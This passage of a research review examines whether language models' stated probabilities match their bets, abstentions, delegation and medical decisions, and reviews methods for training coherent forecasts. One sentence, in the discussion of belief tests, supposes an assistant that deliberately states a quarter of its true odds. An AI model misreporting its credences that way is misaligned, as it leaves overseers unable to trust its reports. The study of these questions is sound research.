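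### Reasons for a mismatch

The model states its probability before seeing the market price and bets after seeing it. A price based on the judgment of at least 100 forecasters is evidence, so a sensible model should usually move towards it. The prompt includes a warning that the market is "inefficient and may not reflect the true odds", which justifies moving less but not ignoring the price. The model could therefore rationally change its belief between the two measurements, and the design does not rule this out.

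If a model moved its credence part of the way toward the market price, it would bet less but on the same side. In the revenue example, if the price lowered the model's credence from 0.60 to 0.50, it should still bet $8.40 on "yes", which is closer to the original optimum of $26.70 than no bet would be. So partial deference to the market cannot explain the bets on the wrong side, or why most models did worse than if they had never bet.

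Complete deference to the market could explain many of the bets that contradict a model's stated probability. A model that adopted the market's probability would expect no gain from either side, but the prompt requires a bet, so it would have to choose arbitrarily. About half of its bets would then contradict its earlier probability, even though none contradicted its credence at the time. A rational model might also move its credence past the price. For example, a model that started at 0.35 and saw a price of 0.30 might move to 0.20 if it thought that crowds generally overestimate the probability of unlikely events. The control experiment cannot rule this out, because a market price gives no new information about a fair coin. Researchers could remove the problem by also showing the price when they ask for the probability, or by drawing prices at random and telling the model that they are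 random.

Risk aversion is a weaker explanation. It could account for a model staking far less than the full $100 that is always optimal under linear utility, but it alone gives no reason to bet on the wrong side.

The models may also have misunderstood what makes a bet good. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.30 and the price is 0.10, it should bet on "yes", although the event will probably not happen. A model that backed the more likely outcome would bet on "no". The coin experiment could easily miss this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. Betting on whether a die will land on six, at a price of 0.10, would be a better control.

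Token probabilities from a forced one-letter answer add a further problem. The model cannot reason before it answers, as in the diabetes experiment, but it may reason before it bets. If the probability of T were 0.98 on the revenue question, the logarithmic optimum would be a stake of $96, and a model that reasoned its way to an estimate of 0.55 and bet sensibly on it would appear to be making a huge mistake. Token probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with an average error of 0.43 across the paper's experiments, compared with 0.13 for stated numbers. But bets also failed to match the stated numbers, so the one-letter format cannot fully explain the mismatch.

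Small differences also matter when a stated probability is near the price. At a price of 0.454, credences of 0.45 and 0.46 require bets on opposite sides. A model that reasons from scratch each time could easily vary by that one point, and the match rate counts the resulting reversal the same as a contradiction of 40 points.

The experiment establishes that these models' stated probabilities poorly predicted how they would bet at a displayed price. It is less clear that the models bet against their beliefs. The prompt told them to form an estimate before betting, so the most direct test would compare each bet with the estimate in the same reply.

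### Defending and checking answers

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models defend the answers they are confident in. They asked a model questions about code, science, mathematics and general facts, then challenged its answers, for instance by telling it that an answer was incorrect. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the share of answers in that group that the model kept. A correlation of 1 means that the share always rose with confidence.

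Under this test, how readily a model should defer depends on the task and the user, but it should not defer more often when it is more confident. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* uses the same standard.

The researchers measured confidence by the token probability that the answer was true and, for the open models, by the share of 100 new answers that agreed with the original. The last column of the table shows how much more often a model kept correct answers than incorrect ones.

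| Model | Consistency, token probability | Consistency, repeated answers | Correct answers kept more often by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not tested | 8 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not tested | 17 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 18 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not tested | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not tested | 34 points |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 | 18 points |
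| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 | 17 points |

A model can seem consistent or inconsistent depending on how one measures its confidence. On the factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 with token probabilities and 0.64 with repeated answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems inconsistent by its token probabilities, yet it was the best at keeping correct answers and giving up incorrect ones. Either it had information about which answers were wrong that the token probabilities did not capture, or it found its mistakes only by reasoning again after the challenge. GPT-4o mini shows the reverse pattern. A high score also does not require a large effect, because a model whose rate of keeping answers rose steadily with confidence from 60% to 61% would score 1.

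In a similar experiment with 400 trivia questions, the models could call a reliable search tool and were supposed to use it only when unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate at best for most models. It was close to zero for Mistral's stated probabilities and Llama's token probabilities.

Across all the experiments, better calibrated models were hardly more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17, though seven models are too few to be sure. Confidence from repeated answers predicted behaviour best on average, and stated probabilities predicted it worst. But these averages compare different tasks, because the researchers used repeated answers only when they challenged the models, and stated probabilities only for the bets and searches.

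### Abstaining when errors are costly

Researchers can avoid the market price altogether by letting a model choose between answering a question and abstaining. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models 1 point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering with a credence of c has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so a model that maximises its expected score should answer only if c is at least

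λ / (1 + λ)

This threshold is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence barely changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, their decisions at penalties of 10 or more matched the rule between 12% and 62% of the time. Instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

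Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold rule to the models' stated confidences. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The evidence that they have this information is thin on the hardest questions, because all ten models scored below 0 even with the rule, and abstaining every time would have scored 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the rule most often, but its stated confidence averaged 85%, and a model that is sure of its wrong answers matches the rule by giving them.

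These choices also reveal very little about the models' credences. A model that answers at every penalty either has a credence above 99% in every answer or is not using the payoffs, and the stated confidences make the second explanation far more plausible.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or its topic and wording did. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

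They also intervened inside one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, by comparing its internal activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then adding the difference to its activity while it answered new questions. Pushing the model towards high confidence reduced abstention, and pushing it the other way increased it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the difference probably also included an inclination to abstain, because the researchers had selected the contrasting questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and in the abstain option.

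The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models abstain more when they are less confident, while Wang and colleagues tested whether they abstain at the right level of confidence. A model that abstains only when its confidence is below 20% could pass the first test perfectly and fail the second at any high penalty. Kumaran and colleagues also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The prompts differed as well. Kumaran and colleagues told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and in another experiment gave them a numerical confidence threshold, which the models used. Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. The failure that Wang and colleagues found may therefore lie mostly in turning payoffs into a threshold. Newer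 models may do this better, since Smolin and Wilder found much smaller framing effects in the most capable models.

### Delegating and staking points

Models also make some use of their confidence when they can pass a question to someone else. In a game from Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model either answers a question or delegates it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and tries to maximise the team's correct answers. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, Ackerman found a correlation of at most 0.3 between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had previously answered it correctly. When Ackerman instead measured confidence by the spread of the model's token probabilities, the correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better. Some models were very reluctant to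 delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, much as the models in the penalty experiment were reluctant to abstain.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports the clearest relationship between stakes and accuracy. Three models predicted whether six other models would solve mathematics and logic problems, and staked between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction at even odds, with no market price. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 were right 74% of the time, compared with 99% for stakes of at least 40,000.

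Part of this pattern probably comes from the order of the bets. The models learned the results after each of four rounds, and their accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. Their average balance also grew from 1 million to 6.7 million, and they could not stake more than their balance in any round. They could stake an average of less than 7,000 on each of the 150 bets in the first round, but could place larger bets later, when their predictions were better. Todasco also did not ask the models for separate probabilities, so the stakes show that the models could distinguish safer predictions from riskier ones, but not whether they bet on the probabilities they would have stated.

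Acting on a stated probability does not help a model much if the probability is too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested overestimated its chances of completing tasks, though most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. If such a model puts its chance of success at 90% when it is really 50%, and a failure loses four times what a success gains, it will take on the task because 90% is above the 80% it needs to break even. That choice is consistent with its stated probability, but the model would lose an average of 1.5 times what a success gains.

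## Testing for a belief behind a model's decisions

In experiments with bets and penalties, researchers tell a model what it can win or lose and assume that it tries to maximise its score. If its choices contradict its stated probabilities, those probabilities may not be its credences, or it may not be trying to maximise its score. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues derive two conditions that stated probabilities must meet if they are the credences behind a model's decisions, whatever its preferences. To test these conditions, a researcher needs the model's stated probability for each case, its decision in a separate context, and what was actually true.

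### Decisions that carry extra information

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. In separate conversations, it recommends treatment for 40 of the patients. Of those 40, 24 are ill, compared with 6 of the other 60. The stated probability is well calibrated, but it leaves out information that affected the decisions. If the model's credence had been 0.3 for every patient, it could not have picked out the ill ones, and about 30% of each group would have been ill.

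A stated probability is sufficient if the decision adds no information about the truth once we know that probability:

P(decision | stated probability, ill) = P(decision | stated probability, healthy)

The model's utilities cannot explain a violation because the expected utility of treatment, p × U(treat, ill) + (1 − p) × U(treat, healthy), is the same for all patients with the same p. Randomness in the choices can't explain it either. The proof covers every agent that sets the probabilities q of its acts so as to maximise

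Σ qₐ × EU(a) − C(q)

where C is any strictly convex function, such as a penalty for departing from a default policy. Yamin and colleagues show that the condition also holds for agents that follow prospect theory, a psychological model in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The argument assumes that utilities depend only on the act and the patient's true state. Suppose the model gives 50 children and 50 adults a 30% chance of illness each, but 20 of the children and only 10 of the adults are ill. If it considers a missed illness worse in a child and so treats all the children and none of the adults, 40% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones will be ill. The model would fail the test even though it believed what it said. Yamin and colleagues would count its use of age as part of its belief, since an outside observer can't tell that use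 of age apart from a belief.

### Choices that shift in one direction

A model that stated random numbers and decided by tossing a coin would satisfy sufficiency, because its decisions would carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require choices to respond to the stated probability. If there are only two acts, how often the model chooses one of them must move in a single direction as the stated probability rises.

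With more acts, the condition uses the difference between an act's utility if the patient is ill and its utility if the patient is healthy, dₐ = U(a, ill) − U(a, healthy). The act's expected utility is U(a, healthy) + p × dₐ, so a higher probability of illness favours acts with a higher d. For any two stated probabilities p and p′ with p below p′, the choice probabilities must satisfy

Σ qₐ(p) × dₐ ≤ Σ qₐ(p′) × dₐ

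The proof is short. At p, the agent does at least as well with the choice probabilities q(p) as it would with q(p′), and at p′ the reverse is true. Adding these two inequalities cancels C and leaves

(p′ − p) × Σ (qₐ(p′) − qₐ(p)) × dₐ ≥ 0

In the following example, d is 1 for diagnosing an illness, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 0 for ruling the illness out.

| Stated probability | Diagnose | Defer | Rule out | Average d |
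|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.9 |

The model passes because the average d rises throughout, even though the model defers more often in the middle than at either end. A tester who doesn't know the values of d can use a linear program to search for any that make the average rise. Because any such values are accepted, a model can pass even if its decisions run in the wrong direction. For example, a model that diagnosed the healthiest patients and ruled out illness in the sickest would pass with the values of d reversed.

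### What the two conditions can establish

Yamin and colleagues prove that, if the stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes meet both conditions, no further test of such data could rule out the stated probabilities as the model's credences without assumptions about its utilities. Some nearly rational agent could hold those credences and produce exactly the same data. (This result requires C to be convex but not strictly convex.) The proof constructs such an agent. Because the choices are monotone, some utilities and some C make the observed choice probabilities optimal. Because sufficiency holds, an agent who knows only the stated probability can reproduce the observed relation between decisions and outcomes.

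Yamin and colleagues accept that passing the tests is closer to not refuting the stated probabilities than to proving that the model believes them. The tests cannot rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent, such as an assistant that always states a quarter of its true odds.

A model can also pass if its stated probabilities have nothing to do with its decisions. Suppose it states the probability the evidence supports but treats everyone over 60 and nobody else. Its decisions add no information about the illness, because the stated probability already accounts for age. An accurate probability passes the sufficiency test whatever rule the model uses to decide. If the share of patients over 60 rises with the risk of illness, the model also treats more often as its stated probability rises.

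The sufficiency test is not designed to detect decisions that use less information than the stated probabilities contain. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible real case. ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, identified only 48% of the emergencies in a set of test cases while sending about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department. Decisions based on the probabilities stated by GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, would have identified more emergencies at the same rate of false alarms. The service's undisclosed instructions and safeguards may explain the difference.

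### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to the models and medical tasks that they later used to estimate the costs of mistakes. The models were GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

Every model failed the strict sufficiency test on every task. The test estimates conditional mutual information, which is zero if the decision adds no information beyond the stated probability. The estimates ranged from 0.02 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task to 0.42 for Llama on the crying task, and all 16 confidence intervals excluded zero.

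To measure how much this extra information helped, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the true condition. They trained it once with only the stated probability and once with the decision added. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error. Negative values mean that it made the predictions slightly worse.

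| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is true on average, and only half of the 16 reductions were clearly above zero. But on heart disease, even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out information that would have reduced the remaining error by a tenth. Some of the small values may also reflect caution rather than complete reporting, because some models deferred almost every time on some tasks, so their decisions could reveal little about what they had left out.

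A model can fail the strict test without hiding anything, because its stated probabilities vary. Repeated answers to the same question about the same patient had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Suppose the evidence supports 0.2 for one patient and 0.4 for another, but the model happens to state 0.3 for both. When it decides in a separate context, it reasons through the evidence again and is more likely to treat the higher-risk patient. The decision then carries information that the stated 0.3 lacks, even though the model reported as honestly as it could.

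Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities, the violations remained and often grew. This is expected, because a recalibrated probability depends only on the stated one, so it can't restore information the model left out.

The models did better on the test of monotone choice. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and looked for values of d that made the average rise from each group to the next. The average clearly rose in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six others, the average may not have risen between some groups. Only Llama on the fever task violated the condition, and its average fell by as little as 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

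Probabilities that predict decisions well can still be incoherent. Yamin and colleagues asked the models for the probability of illness with one of the patient's attributes left out, then for the probability given each possible value of that attribute. The models usually broke the expected-evidence rule by much more than a random forest trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

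The wording of the probability question also matters. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues told the models the penalty for each mistake when asking for a decision, and tried including the same penalties in the probability question. With the penalties included, the probabilities' measured shortfall from sufficiency grew by 2.5 to 11.3 percentage points for three of the four models and shrank by 1.1 points for Llama. A plain question about the patient, without the penalties, therefore seems better for eliciting the credence that guides the decision.

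### One hidden number behind 16 answers

If every answer is a noisy sign of a belief, a researcher can estimate the belief by combining many answers. Smolin and Wilder do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by inferring one hidden number for each case from some of a model's answers, then test whether that number predicts the other answers. They judge the attribution of a belief by whether it helps an observer predict what the model does, and they leave open whether the model really holds that belief.

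They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains with 500 cases each. One was screening for chronic kidney disease, using data from a US health survey. Another was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, using transcripts of games between language models. In the third, the models predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result. Each model answered 16 questions about every case, each in a separate context. The table shows the kidney disease versions of these questions.

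| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 | A number from 0 to 1, one of five ranges, or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 10%. |
| Costs | 4 | Failing to screen an ill patient is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy one. |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 9 points if the patient is ill and lose 1 point if not. |

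The hidden number z lies between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision, the probability that the model acts is

logit P(act | z) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the log odds, log(z / (1 − z)). Each question has its own α and β, and β is positive, so a higher z always makes the model more likely to act. A large β means that its choices switch sharply near one value of z, and a small β means that they are mostly noise. The stated probability follows a beta distribution whose average is z, which puts z on the same scale as a probability. Given z, the answers are independent, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

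Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other parameters from about two-thirds of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases ranked correctly (0.5 for guessing). Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Adding another hidden number or allowing a more flexible relation between z and the answers did not improve the predictions.

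### Predicting unfamiliar questions

A prediction is more impressive if the observer has never seen the model answer that kind of question. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted a version in which all the framings share the same α and β:

logit P(act | z) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(t))

Here t is the decision threshold that the prompt implies. If α is 0, the model acts half the time when z equals t, and about 92% of the time when β = 3, z = 0.2 and t = 0.1.

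They fitted this version to two of the three framings (thresholds and costs, for example) and predicted choices in the third (bets). They also predicted choices in a new domain, and in a new domain and framing at once. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than those about familiar questions.

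For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.92, where chance is 0.5, a stated probability that gave 0.88 would recover 0.38 / 0.42, or about 90%. For weak models it recovered much less. Pal and colleagues had found that stated probabilities predicted bets poorly, but they tested older models and showed the models a market price when they bet.

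Smolin and Wilder also checked sufficiency, using z in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the decisions added little information about the truth beyond z (less than 5% on a relative measure). This suggests that noise in individual answers may explain part of the universal failure in the medical experiments. However, the studies used different models and measures, and Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, which makes the test easier to pass.

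A good score doesn't show that z is a degree of belief. Every question about a patient comes with the same profile, so a model that scored patients by age and blood pressure would also give answers that one number could predict. That number might measure how alarming a profile looks rather than how probable the disease is. Transfer between framings is better evidence, because the model has to compare the number with different thresholds correctly. But, as with single bets, a capable model could do this by writing down an estimate and applying the threshold to it.

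### Thresholds that move with the wording

Predictable choices need not follow the instructions. A model that always demanded twice the stated threshold would be easy to predict once its α and β were known. Its actual threshold is the value of z at which it acts half the time:

actual threshold = e^(−α/β) / (1 + e^(−α/β))

Suppose a threshold question and a bet both imply a threshold of 10%, and β is 2 for both, but α is 4.4 for the question and 2.8 for the bet. The model's actual threshold is then about 10% for the question and 20% for the bet. If z is 0.15 for a patient, the model will recommend screening 72% of the time but accept the bet only 34% of the time.

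Smolin and Wilder show these thresholds for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. The weaker models' actual thresholds were often far from the instructed ones and differed systematically between equivalent framings, with bets often producing higher thresholds. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions most closely, and these framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

The method can't determine whether a bet raises a weaker model's threshold or lowers its credence, because a change in α could represent either. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities stated by six small models did shift when the prompt mentioned payoffs, by between 0.10 and 0.27 after allowing for sampling noise.

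Agreement between framings doesn't guarantee that a model uses the right threshold either. In the emergency triage study, Yamin and colleagues told models how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, then estimated the ratio that best explained the models' decisions. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely, even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 adjusted its decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was 100 to 1 or 1 to 10. Results were similar when the prompt directly stated the implied thresholds of about 1% and 91%, so difficulty with the arithmetic is probably not the main reason.

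Capable models also remain sensitive to wording when the prompt gives no payoffs. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal disputes. One version of a prompt might say that an option has a 60% chance of a favourable outcome, and another that it has a 40% chance of not achieving it. The wording changed the recommendation in 32% of comparisons overall, with rates of 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The recommendation reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of comparisons. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" to "no" when the prompt mentioned failure.

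Random variation was too small to explain the effect of wording. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating the same prompt changed the answer 7% of the time, while rewording it changed the answer 34% of the time. The rate for rewording fell to about 7% when the prompt stated both probabilities.

These findings are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder, whose equivalent prompts always fixed a threshold. Zhang and colleagues let the models decide how much risk was acceptable, so a small change in emphasis could change a close decision. Their prompts also stated the probability of success, so the models' credences in success probably did not differ much. The wording probably changed how the models valued the outcomes or how much certainty they required. Someone who inferred credences from the models' recommendations would mistake this for a change of belief.

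### How much depends on the reasoning already written

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's credence depends on the reasoning it happens to write. For each case, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about how likely an event was, without asking for a number. They then made five copies of each conversation and asked for a probability in each copy. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 750 answers per model and domain.

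Copies that shared their reasoning gave more similar answers than copies that did not. The shared reasoning typically accounted for about half the variance between answers about the same case. For example, suppose the average answers for different pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the answers of copies with the same reasoning also have a standard deviation of 0.10 around their average. The variances add, so the overall standard deviation is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14, and the shared reasoning accounts for half the variance.

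Smolin and Wilder also put all 16 questions to copies of the model that shared the same reasoning, using 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers generally predicted one another better when the copies shared reasoning than when they didn't, sometimes by a wide margin. But answers about the same case usually predicted one another fairly well even when the reasoning differed. The belief therefore seems to depend partly on the model's training and the evidence, and partly on the reasoning in a particular conversation.

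Someone who wants to know why an assistant installed a software update should question a copy that has the assistant's reasoning in its context, because a fresh conversation could produce a different credence. The copy's answer could still differ from the credence behind the decision, since about half of the variance arose after the copies separated. The copy might also just be interpreting the written reasoning. If the assistant wrote that failure "looks unlikely", ten copies may all answer 0.2, even if the assistant installed the update for a reason it never wrote down.

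## Training models to be coherent

If copies of a model that share no reasoning give different probabilities for the same event, a developer may want to fix the inconsistency. Researchers have tried adjusting a model's forecasts after it makes them, rewarding accurate forecasts, penalising incoherent ones, and training a model to act on the probabilities it states. Each method reduced at least some inconsistencies, but the improvements did not always extend to other tests.

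### Adjusting forecasts afterwards

Paleka and colleagues calculate their arbitrage metric by finding the consistent prices that maximize a trader's guaranteed profit. Their ArbitrageForecaster uses those prices as its forecasts. When someone asks it whether a bill will pass, it writes a related question, such as whether the bill will fail, and asks a language model both. If the model answers 0.5 for passing and 0.6 for failing, ArbitrageForecaster returns about 0.45 for the original question.

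The adjusted forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other, because the method writes new related questions for every question it receives. If the model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7, the adjusted forecasts for the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the adjustment up to four times, each time starting from the previous round's forecasts. For negation, four rounds require 16 forecasts from the model to answer one question.

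With GPT-4o-mini, the procedure made forecasts more consistent on the rules it targeted. Consistency improved most on negation and least on the expected-evidence rule. Targeting negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. However, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

The lack of any gain in accuracy is consistent with the small size of the guaranteed improvement. Moving to the trader's prices improves the total logarithmic score whatever happens, but the guaranteed improvement is only as large as the trader's profit, which is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. By comparison, a forecast of 0.7 for an event that occurs has a penalty of 0.36. The improvement is also shared between the two questions, and ArbitrageForecaster returns an answer to only one of them.

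*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes another adjustment that needs no training. The model writes several alternatives to its answer and gives its confidence in each one separately. The method then divides the model's confidence in its answer by the sum of its confidences in the answer and the alternatives. If a model gives its answer 0.9 and two alternatives 0.6 and 0.3, its adjusted confidence is 0.5. This is meant to correct for a model's tendency to accept whatever claim it is shown when it knows little about the subject.

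### Rewarding accurate forecasts

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Its reward was 1 + 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If its chance of being right is c, the expected reward is

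c + 2cq − q²

which is highest when q equals c. The reward scores each question separately, so it never compares the answers to related questions.

The model still became somewhat more consistent overall, but its average arbitrage profit on negations rose from 0.043 to 0.063. This may be because only 2,000 additional training questions asked for the probability of "yes", while the others asked for a name, a place or something similar.

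Without the extra 1 for a right answer, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 about 40% of the time. Such an answer is honest and receives no penalty, but it is useless. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar problem with other poorly designed rewards, which made models less accurate than training for accuracy alone did, mainly on harder questions.

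### Penalising sure losses

Training on outcomes requires questions with known answers. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes penalties that need only the model's own answers. One is the arbitrage profit available from betting against the model's answers to groups of questions with known logical relations. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role in each group, because it is unclear whether a model playing two characters should give both the same beliefs. The questions should include several wordings of each problem, and a second model could search for questions that the first handles badly.

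Andrews proposes a similar penalty for inconsistent preferences, based on a 1967 theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model spends $10 on one basket of groceries when another would have cost $8. After prices change, it spends $10 on the other basket when the first would have cost $9. Each time, the model passes up a cheaper basket, which suggests that it prefers the one it bought, so no fixed preferences explain both choices. The contradiction disappears if we ignore savings of up to 10%, so the penalty is 0.1. Andrews ran no training experiments and stresses that these penalties can only supplement other training, since a coherent model may still have terrible beliefs and goals.

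In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou used reinforcement learning to penalise Dutch books on four types of related questions. The resulting model was more coherent than one fine-tuned on Brier scores, both on data similar to the training data and on other data. Training for coherence therefore seems to improve coherence more than training for accuracy does.

A Dutch book penalty does not favour any particular coherent answer. Assistant D, which assigned a probability of 0.2 to an update failing and 1 to it succeeding, could avoid the penalty by changing these to 0.1 and 0.9. It could also avoid it by answering 0.5 to both, or 0.9 and 0.1.

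*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives such penalties a more ambitious role by proposing that a model understands a set of words to the degree that traders cannot exploit its answers about them. More exactly, no trader who bets on at most k logically related claims can guarantee a profit above ε. The related claims may be the same statement in two question formats. The definition includes the limit k because checking a large set of claims for full coherence can take an impractical amount of computation. Before any coherence training, Qwen2.5 7B was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median arbitrage profit against it was 0.43 on questions about which of two mountains is higher. By this definition, it understands "capital of" better than "higher than".

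Dragonevskiy also proves that learning to predict text can cause incoherence. Suppose one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it. The first writes 70% of their texts in a formal style, and the second 30%. If both write equally often, a perfect text predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. More data cannot remove this difference, because the style does indicate which author is likely to be writing. But a user's choice of a formal style is not evidence about the claim.

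Freedom from arbitrage is too weak a definition of understanding. By that definition, a model that answers 0.5 to everything would understand every word perfectly, and so would one with consistent beliefs about a flat Earth. Dragonevskiy acknowledges both problems and calls coherence necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

Training also produced uninformative answers. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on factual questions and added a penalty for Dutch books between a claim and its negation, and between two formats of the same claim. In two of four runs, the model became coherent but less accurate. Some of the failed models gave every claim a probability of 0.5, while others gave extreme, consistent probabilities that had little to do with the truth. Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers mostly prevented this, and eight of ten further runs met the stability criterion.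 The table shows the arbitrage profits on new questions.

| Training | Negations (median) | Two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and Dutch book penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty alone produced part of the improvement on negations, but only the Dutch book penalty made answers in the two formats agree more closely. The model trained with both penalties answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83% after training on facts alone, so becoming more coherent did not make it less accurate.

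### Training models to act on their own probabilities

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families to use their own probabilities, which none of the methods above does. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and hospital readmissions. For each case, they first asked the model five times for the probability of an event, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers to get its reference belief. Then, in a new context, they gave the model the same evidence and a decision to make, and it stated a probability and chose an act in the same reply.

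Each decision had two possible mistakes, acting when the event does not occur (a false positive) and failing to act when it does (a false negative). Acting and not acting have equal expected costs at

threshold = false-positive cost / (false-positive cost + false-negative cost)

so the model should act if the event's probability is at or above this value. In one case, a university can offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100 / 1,100, or about 9%.

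Yamin and colleagues used five thresholds between 9% and 91% and framed each decision in eight ways, without stating the threshold. At the 9% threshold, for example, a model could pay 100 to insure against a loss of 1,100, stake 100 to win 1,000, or give up a flat fee of 100 for a payment of 1,100 if the event occurs.

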